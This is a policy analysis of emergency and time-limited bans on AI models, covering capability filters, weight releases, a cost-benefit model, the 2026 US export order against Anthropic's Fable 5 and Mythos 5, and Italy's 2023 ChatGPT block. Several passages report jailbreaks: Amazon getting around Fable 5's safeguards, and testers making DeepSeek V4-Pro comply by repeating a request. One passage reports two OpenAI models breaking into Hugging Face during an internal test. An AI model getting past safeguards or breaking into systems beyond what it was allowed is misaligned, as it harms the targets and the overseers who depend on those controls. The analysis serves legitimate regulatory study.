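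Giving the decision to another body makes expiry a real possibility. The assault weapons ban, Section 702 and the cybersecurity law all lapsed when renewal required Congress to act. In Australia, where a minister must approve extensions, one of the three financial orders lapsed and two continued. These cases are good evidence that an outside body can end a measure, but they don't tell us much about whether it ends the right ones, because party politics, bargaining and inaction also decided some of them. A small technical panel with a fixed deadline might judge an AI ban better than a legislature. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes something similar for major American regulations, with each agency's inspector general comparing predicted costs and benefits with actual ones. The idea still needs testing, and Manns recommends a pilot study.

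Under the remaining design, the regulator can renew a ban only if it has new evidence. This resembles what Gangur (2025), in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, calls a conditional sunset, where a law's end depends on a condition instead of a date. None of the measures described here used a strict version of this rule, so there is no record of how well it works. ESMA could hardly have met it while its binary options ban was working, because a working ban leaves little new harm to record. An AI regulator could still look for new evidence by repeating its tests.

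The evidence is strong enough to reject automatic renewal and to distrust renewal by the official who imposed the ban. It weakly favours giving the decision to someone else, while the case for requiring new evidence rests on reasoning alone. An AI law could require both a separate decision-maker and new evidence. For example, if a regulator banned a model's hacking functions for 60 days, it would repeat the tests on the developer's latest version by day 45, and a separate panel would decide by day 60 whether the danger remained. If the panel made no decision, the ban would end.

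## What can be switched off in a deployed AI model

A panel needs to know exactly what the regulator told the developer to switch off in order to decide on day 60 whether a ban should continue. That could be a single capability, the whole model, or something in between. The regulator could also forbid the developer to publish the weights.

The idea of graduated restrictions comes largely from *Deployment Corrections* by O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), who adapted it from cybersecurity incident response. They listed limits on who may use a model, how often, with which features and for what purposes, with full shutdown as the last resort. In one scenario, a developer raises its hourly request limit, and users discover that this makes autonomous agents practical. Some use the agents to destabilise a government. The developer then restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers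 such as emergency services.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote for developers, but the approach has since appeared in a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would direct the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider making large developers prepare a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Its measures include slowing a model down, disabling a capability and moving users to an earlier version.

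### One capability

Developers usually switch off a capability without changing the model, by adding a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks or redirects the risky ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's filter redirected risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which couldn't reason well enough to complete them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that requests were redirected in under 5 per cent of sessions, so most users would rarely notice a ban of this kind.

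The hard part is deciding what the filter should block. ESMA could define a binary option by its payout, which is a term of the contract. A model has no such term by which to define a harmful use, and attackers and defenders use much the same skills. Even a security fix can help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

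Anthropic restricts its Opus 5 and 5.5 models by task. They may hand a request to a weaker model if it involves writing an exploit (code that uses a flaw to break in), attacking a network to test it, or searching a compiled program for flaws. They will still search source code, the form that programmers write and read, for flaws. This distinction is a sensible but imperfect guess about who is asking. A program's owner has the source code and an attacker often doesn't, but anyone can read the source of open-source software, and security firms routinely attack their clients' networks with permission.

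A filter built quickly has to be crude. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that helpful and harmful research can look alike. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The filter also caught people's questions about their symptoms or lab results. On 7 August, 59 days after launch, Anthropic introduced a better filter that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. A developer under a 60-day ban might need most of that time to build a precise filter, so the regulator should expect the ban to block many harmless requests.

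The alternative is to remove the skill from the model. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by taking security-related material out of the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's hacking test, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained with that material. It failed twice as often but still solved most of the tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the tasks involved writing exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and that part of the skill had come from security content mixed into general training data. Removing more of that data might weaken the skill further, but would probably also make the model somewhat worse at ordinary programming.

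To check a capability ban, a regulator needs to test the model both with and without its filters. Governments can already test models without them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and its British counterpart compared the earlier Kimi K3 with closed American models whose safeguards had been disabled, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Tests with the filters on should use ordinary accounts that the developer can't recognise. If 3,000 requests of one kind all fail, a success rate above one in 1,000 is unlikely, but only for the attacks the testers thought of.

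The filter should also be visible, because an outside tester who gets a poor answer can't otherwise tell whether a filter intervened or the model wasn't good enough. One of Fable 5's filters, which covered requests about building frontier language models, originally gave users no notice when it intervened. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* records the company's decision to change this.

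### One tool or function

A tool is easier to switch off than a skill because it is a separate component. The developer can disconnect the model from a web browser or from the system that runs its code, and a regulator can check this by trying to use the tool. The developer can also limit how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model processes for each account. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) allows models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A daily cap far below that would slow an attacker down, but it would also interrupt large programming jobs, and the attacker could spread the work over many accounts.

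Switching off the developer's tools works poorly on an API, where customers attach their own. The model writes a command as text and the customer's software runs it, so the developer would have to filter the commands instead, and would again have to decide which ones are dangerous.

### A class of users or a channel

A developer can limit a function to approved users or block particular users. Either way, it must check identities, and a regulator can verify the checks by sampling approved accounts and trying to open accounts under false identities. People can still lend, sell or lose their accounts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the users of another company's app are harder to identify than the developer's own paying customers. Nationality is even harder to establish, which became a problem in the June 2026 order against Fable 5.

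The regulator will also want the developer's records, which may be deleted too soon. Forrester reports that Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, so records from the first month of a 60-day ban could be gone by the time it ends. An order should therefore require the developer to preserve them. The AI Kill Switch Act would require this for emergency orders and have officials verify compliance through audits, operating data or on-site inspections.

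Closing a channel is simpler to define. The developer turns off the API or refuses connections from a country, and the regulator checks by trying to connect. But resellers may run their own copies of the model, so the order has to bind them too or require the developer to cut them off. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers reserve the right to impose restrictions in their contracts, which would help avoid disputes when a restriction is needed. Regional blocks usually rely on the user's internet address, which people can disguise with a virtual private network, as some Italians did when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy in 2023.

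### The whole model

Stopping a hosted model completely requires no judgement about which requests are dangerous. The regulator still has to make sure that the developer isn't offering the same model under another name, since a model can have more than one name, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials could compare answers to a fixed set of questions before and after the order, or inspect what the data centre is running.

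The developer can reduce the disruption of switching off a model by moving its users to an earlier one. This helps only if the earlier model lacks the same fault, so the regulator should test it before approving the switch. Some applications will still break because their makers designed them around the newer model's abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. These early shutdowns caused comparatively little disruption because hardly anyone had come to depend on either model. They warn that shutting down a widely used model could cause serious economic damage and, in some industries, deaths.

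Even a complete ban on supply would leave the developer free to use the model internally. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* describes how two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, during an internal OpenAI test in July 2026. A rule on what OpenAI could sell would not have covered that test. A power meant to prevent such incidents would have to cover internal use, which goes well beyond what financial regulators do with products.

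### Released weights

A ban on publishing weights has to come before publication. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own services on 24 October 2026 and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. In those 11 days, Chinese authorities could have tested the finished model and stopped the release. If a developer publishes the weights on launch day, authorities have no such window, so a law would need to require advance notice.

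Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can also no longer monitor use, exclude users or improve the safeguards on existing copies. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because people who hold the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's testers got it to comply just by repeating the request a few times.

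A regulator would still have some influence over the companies that host open models. K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters, far too many to run on an ordinary computer, so most users have to rent access from a hosting company. An order to these companies would inconvenience casual users but do much less to stop a criminal group or government with its own hardware. The regulator's influence also fades as smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier's performance within a year.

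Modified models are also hard to cover in an order, because anyone with the weights can train the model further, strip out its refusals or merge it with another. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with additional training, so an order that named only K3 would not have covered it. A digital fingerprint of the file wouldn't identify modified versions, because changing a single number in the weights changes the fingerprint. An order covering every derivative would include harmless ones, such as a version that a hospital had adapted to summarise notes. It would also leave out a new model trained to imitate the old one's answers, because the two would share no weights. A capability test would define the covered models better, but someone would have to run it on each new version, and nobody has to tell the regulator that a version exists.

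### How soon an equivalent appears

A ban on a hosted model achieves less once people can download an equally capable one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, using a broad index of AI ability. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date, and 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The 64-day figure matters more for a ban because it measures how long after the closed model's launch a downloadable equivalent arrived. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

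Open models are further behind in hacking. On 16 October, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out later, may have narrowed the gap. AISI had earlier measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The delay also varies between kinds of hacking. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 failed to take control in any of 41 tasks that used flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The strongest comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. A ban on that skill might therefore have stayed useful for longer than a ban on simpler attacks.

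The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones. A regulator that relied on public scores could conclude too early that an open equivalent had arrived and that its ban was pointless.

### When a ban is worth its cost

Suppose a regulator bans a model's hacking functions for *T* weeks, and an equivalent model will be available to attackers after *L* weeks. Let *h* be the harm the functions would cause each week, *s* the share of it that users couldn't cause by switching to something already available, and *c* the weekly cost of lost use. The ban is worthwhile if

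*h* × *s* × min(*T*, *L*) > *c* × *T*

The term min(*T*, *L*) is the shorter of *T* and *L*. The ban averts harm only until the equivalent arrives, but the cost continues until the ban ends.

As an invented example, let *h* be $10 million, *s* one half, *c* $3 million and *T* 12 weeks. The ban then averts $5 million of harm in each week that it works and costs $36 million in total.

| Weeks until an equivalent is available (*L*) | Harm averted | Cost of lost use | Net result |
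|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15 million | $36 million | −$21 million |
| 6 | $30 million | $36 million | −$6 million |
| 9 | $45 million | $36 million | +$9 million |
| 12 or more | $60 million | $36 million | +$24 million |

The ban breaks even when *L* is 7.2 weeks. But *L* is measured from the start of the ban, while the published lags are measured from the closed model's launch. If the regulator acts six weeks after launch, a lag of 64 days makes *L* about three weeks, and the ban loses $21 million. A lag of six months makes *L* about 20 weeks, and the ban gains $24 million. The regulator therefore needs an estimate of the lag for the specific capability it wants to ban.

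In the first case, a shorter ban could produce a net gain instead of a loss. Each week of the ban gains a net $2 million before the equivalent arrives and loses $3 million afterwards, so the best ban lasts exactly *L* weeks. With *L* at three, the gain is $6 million. Nobody knows *L* in advance, but the regulator could test important new open-weight models as they come out and end the ban early if one matches the restricted model.

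If banning the whole model raised the weekly cost to $20 million and averted no more harm than a narrower ban, it would not be worthwhile for any length of time, however far behind the open models were. This is the best reason to target a ban narrowly, despite the difficulties.

The least reliable number is *h*. If an attack that costs $10 billion has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each week, the expected harm is $10 million a week. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 million, and the ban costs more than it saves even if no equivalent ever appears. Officials are unlikely to learn which probability is right from a tester's demonstration that a model can break into a network.

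The formula also leaves out what defenders do with the time. AISI treats the lag as a period in which organisations can prepare, and if they repair their systems during a ban, the benefit outlasts the ban. Some organisations can't move that fast. A critic of openly releasing dangerous models, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, said that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change tactics in a week.

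### Hospitals, firms and security teams

A hospital that uses the model in its daily work has to find a substitute, test it and retrain staff, even if the ban is short. If switching costs users $10 million in total, the three-week ban that gained $6 million now loses $4 million, while a 12-week ban that works throughout still gains $14 million. A regulator should therefore be wary of repeated short bans, since users may pay to switch each time. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and safety-critical customers agree beforehand on fallbacks, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. A firm that has built its product on the model may also permanently lose customers who leave during the ban.

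Taking the model away from security teams can increase the harm the ban is meant to reduce. If they would have used it to prevent $2.5 million of damage a week, the weekly cost of the ban rises from $3 million to $5.5 million. That exceeds the $5 million of harm averted, so the ban fails for every value of *L*. The loss could be larger in practice. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that automated searches for flaws might ultimately help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can use them.

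An exemption for approved defenders would recover some of this benefit. ORF Middle East reports that only a few hundred organisations have access to the most capable American hacking models, and objects that nobody can predict who will be attacked next. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the OpenAI breach, according to The Next Web. A ban that exempts defenders would need a way to approve new defenders within hours, while they are still under attack.

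## The 18-day United States order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the American government forced Anthropic to cut off all users of Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including security teams that relied on them for defence. The order is the closest real example of an emergency ban on a frontier model over a dangerous capability, although officials issued it under export law and set no end date.

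### The ten days before the order

On 2 June, President Trump signed an order telling agencies to design a voluntary review of powerful new models by 1 August. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) would let a developer give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified benchmark to decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered", so developers would have to ask whether the scheme applied to them.

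The president's order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing, but another section expressly preserved agencies' existing powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. In late June, the law firm HSF Kramer noted that the government had still not published any procedures, standards or definitions for the review. When officials began to worry about Fable 5, they had no agreed process to follow.

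Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AISI and private firms had done thousands of hours of testing beforehand without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks. But Lawfare reports that an official later said that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay the launch and that the company had declined.

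Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the warning reached the White House partly by chance, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to officials during a call on 11 June about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him.

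### From warning to shutdown

Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government telephoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Some later accounts treat the 90 minutes as the time the order allowed. If the source is right, the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the government issued the order.

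In the letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the text. For individuals, "foreign" meant anyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some of Anthropic's employees.

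Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived and about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. By comparison, ESMA took more than a year to go from its first statement on binary options to a ban.

The order also cut off people who were helping to make the models safer. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that AISI had been testing the models and lost its access.

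### How export law came to cover a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Under its deemed-export rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil is treated as having exported it to the country that person comes from.

The Commerce Department normally announces new controls in public rules, but it can send an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once, and the department doesn't have to consult anyone or publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that officials have used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Public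 restrictions have often followed. The letter to Anthropic was far broader because it covered every foreign person in the world.

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes one as a rule about military-intelligence uses in a group of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for such controls. In the letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they also asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision.

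It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2016, Commerce explained that potential access to a technology is not a release if that access doesn't reveal the technology. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The government's best reply is that access can eventually reveal a great deal through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with enough work.

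*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a different theory, which treats the model's answer as the export. An answer might count as technology if it contains information someone needs to develop a controlled hacking tool. This theory would justify controls on dangerous answers, but the order stopped harmless ones too. To defend stopping both, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so the legal argument would depend on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

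Rozenshtein argues that a control on the weights alone would have a firmer legal basis, but it would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly lock out Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including the researchers needed to fix the fault. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

Nationality was a poor basis for the restriction, because a method of getting past a filter works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. If Anthropic had been able to identify its foreign users, it could have complied by blocking only them, and any American could still have exploited the same weakness. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, so a second, similar order might not cause a worldwide shutdown.

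### Two accounts of the danger

The next day, David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had previously led the administration's AI policy, gave the administration's account. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the government had acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

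Anthropic gave a very different account in its first statement. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence. It also said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, and had found that other public models could discover the same flaws without a jailbreak.

More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals took a similar view in an open letter dated 14 June, which asked the government to lift the order and adopt a new process for assessing AI risks (PYMNTS, *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*). They denied that Fable 5 gave attackers a unique advantage. They argued that AI had been finding flaws and writing working exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year (Fortune, 2026).

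Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, disclosed that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail the first statement had left out. The company then tested other models on the same problem, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

This comparison is the most specific evidence either side has published, although Anthropic ran it on its own product while trying to get that product back on sale. The government has released nothing to support the stronger claim about a cyber weapon. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the department's own experts later praised the old safeguards, which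 the department had treated as an emergency.

But officials did not have those results on 12 June. They had a warning from a major technology company about a model that had been public for three days, and nobody could yet rule out that the technique would unlock something worse. That would have justified a brief restriction while someone repeated Amazon's test on Fable 5 and its competitors, especially if Anthropic really had refused to act. If other models did equally well, attackers could switch to them and the ban would prevent almost nothing.

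The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Lutnick's letter partly relaxing the order, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), referred to "diversion risks", a term in export law for the risk that a product will reach the wrong people. Only better vetting of customers can prevent diversion, so a filter that fixed the jailbreak would not address this concern. Since the government never published a finding, outsiders can't judge whether the eventual remedy matched the problem.

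### The negotiated return

Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and daily talks followed. Fortune (2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei kept a low profile, which reduced friction. Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American institutions, including their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense because the government knew who would be using it.

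Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 to block the technique that Amazon had reported. The company says the filter works in over 99 per cent of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted its controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, and customers regained Fable 5 the next day, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports. The controls had lasted 18 days and the public shutdown 19 days. Anthropic was to arrange access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services as soon as it could.

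The return came with conditions. Lutnick wrote in his final letter that Anthropic had agreed to actively look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for*. Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved American organisations, though Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners.

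Anthropic described its side of the arrangement as four commitments:

- It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

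None of these obligations has a published end date, so they could last for years, although the order itself lasted 18 days. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He was using the language of licensing four weeks after the president had disclaimed any mandatory licence.

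Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. A regulator could use such a scale as a trigger, for example by acting only when a technique scores highly on the first two measures. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first. But the regulator would have to set the threshold itself, because the companies drafting the scale also sell the models that the regulator would restrict.

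### OpenAI's staged release

Without issuing an order, the government asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved organisations while officials looked into security concerns. OpenAI released the model to this group on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned, and officials cleared it for wider release in July.

A staged release probably did less damage than the Fable 5 shutdown, since nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6. Reviewing a model before launch is also the approach set out in the June executive order. But OpenAI received the request less than two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's main product offline, so it had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary such a review can be in those circumstances. An informal request also gives customers and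 courts even less to examine than a secret letter does.

### Legion's lawsuit

The only court challenge to the Fable 5 order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have cut them off even if Anthropic had been able to keep its American users online.

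Legion sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to request an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying that a firm that loses ground while AI advances quickly can't recover it later.

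Access to Fable 5 returned eight days after Legion filed its case, and Legion then dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented Legion, confirms that the dismissal followed the return of access. No judge decided whether the order was lawful or whether remote use of a model is an export. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may bring companies faster and better results than litigation, and cooperation worked for Anthropic. Legion could not take that approach because it had nothing the government wanted and was not part of the talks.

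### The order as a product intervention

The order had a clear target but lacked most of the other parts of a product intervention power. The military intelligence rule in export law nominally supplied a trigger, but Lutnick did not state any facts that satisfied it, so Anthropic had to guess which evidence might change his mind.

The order's target was also too narrow in that Lutnick named only two models, both from Anthropic, whose tests suggest that competing models could do the same things. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models, which encouraged claims that it was punishing Anthropic over a separate dispute with the Pentagon. A rule based on a capability test would have covered every model that met its threshold, or shown no reason to single out Fable 5.

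The order had no expiry date or scheduled review. Commerce reviewed it in private talks with Anthropic, and the only official testers Anthropic mentions in its account of the settlement worked for the department that had issued the order. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, which was one formal way to seek relief. But individual licences are meant for identifiable customers, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Lutnick published no criteria for lifting the restriction as a whole.

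In the order's defence, it ended sooner than many fixed-term bans would have. A 60-day ban might have kept Fable 5 offline until August if officials had not revoked it early. But both sides had unusually strong reasons to settle. Anthropic had recently filed to go public at a valuation above $900 billion, and the government risked undermining confidence in the whole American AI industry. A smaller developer with less to offer might have waited much longer, and the letter contained no provision that would have ended the restriction.

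Anthropic showed that a developer can shut down a hosted model within hours and produce a new filter in less than three weeks. But Anthropic controlled the servers and had decided to comply, so the result doesn't extend to downloadable weights or to a company that resists. The case is also weak evidence about whether shutdowns make the public safer, since nobody has published an estimate of the attacks this one prevented or the defensive work it interrupted.

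The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government suspends a widely used model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would do the safety review, and the export office could impose restrictions only based on CAISI's written findings. The 30-day limit would not have shortened this 19-day order, but Anthropic would have known from the first evening how long the order could last without new evidence.

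The proposed standard of harm is too strict for an emergency power. On 12 June, nobody had shown that anyone had used the technique to cause harm, and the same would be true of a much more serious jailbreak on the day someone discovered it. A better standard would follow the phenformin case and require written evidence that serious harm is likely to occur before an ordinary investigation could finish, along with a test of whether other available models can do the same thing.

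## National blocks on chatbots and their measured effects

American officials used export law against Fable 5. Regulators in other countries have restricted AI services under data protection and online safety law, usually for a few weeks or months. They acted over privacy and sexual images rather than hacking, but their cases show how companies respond to losing a national market and how easily users get around a block.

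### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation after press reports. On 30 March, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

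The bug alone would have been a poor reason for a ban, because OpenAI fixed it quickly and it had potentially affected only 440 Italian users. But the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) explains that the investigation raised wider concerns. OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data, seemed to have no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also gave out false information about people. Most of these problems dated from ChatGPT's launch 120 days earlier, and by March it had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy.

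The Garante's president signed the order alone under a procedure for urgent cases. Il Foglio (2023) reported that such an order lapses unless the authority's four-member panel confirms it within a month. The panel confirmed this one on 8 April. The confirmation requirement is a useful safeguard, although the president also sits on the panel. Carlo Blengino, a lawyer whom Benedetto (2023) quoted on a mailing list, complained that the order didn't explain why the matter was too urgent for the panel to meet first. His criticism is fair, since most of the problems were four months old.

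The legal basis was Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It lets a regulator limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently, and sets no maximum length for a temporary ban. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the order took effect when OpenAI received it and gave the company 20 days to respond. OpenAI blocked Italian users itself. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government.

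### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April and spoke to the panel by video two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before ChatGPT could return. OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models on personal data, and show users the explanation before they signed up. It had to let people object to this use of their data and have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. It also had to stop using its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and ask users their age.

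On 28 April, 17 days after the Garante set these conditions, OpenAI reported that it had met all seven. DW reported ChatGPT's return the same day. OpenAI also made the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, so people outside Italy gained some of the same rights.

The changes were fairly shallow. The age check relied on whatever date of birth a new user typed in, and OpenAI said it was still researching how to correct false statements. Lewis Silkin's *At the speed of AI* noted that it was still unclear whether OpenAI had lawfully collected its existing training data or would delete it on request.

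The last two conditions were due after ChatGPT had returned. OpenAI had to run an information campaign by 15 May, with content agreed with the Garante, and submit a plan for proper age verification by 31 May. It submitted the plan on time, but for the campaign it placed notices in two newspapers and gave an interview to one of them without agreeing the content with the Garante. The Garante objected, but it had lost most of its bargaining power once ChatGPT was back online. It could have tried to reimpose the ban, but instead it fined OpenAI the following year. A regulator should therefore make a company meet the hardest conditions before its product returns.

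### The fine and the Rome court

Italy's privacy watchdog fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in December 2024 (ABC News, *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*). OpenAI challenged the fine, and in March 2025 a court in Rome suspended payment on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. The same court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026.

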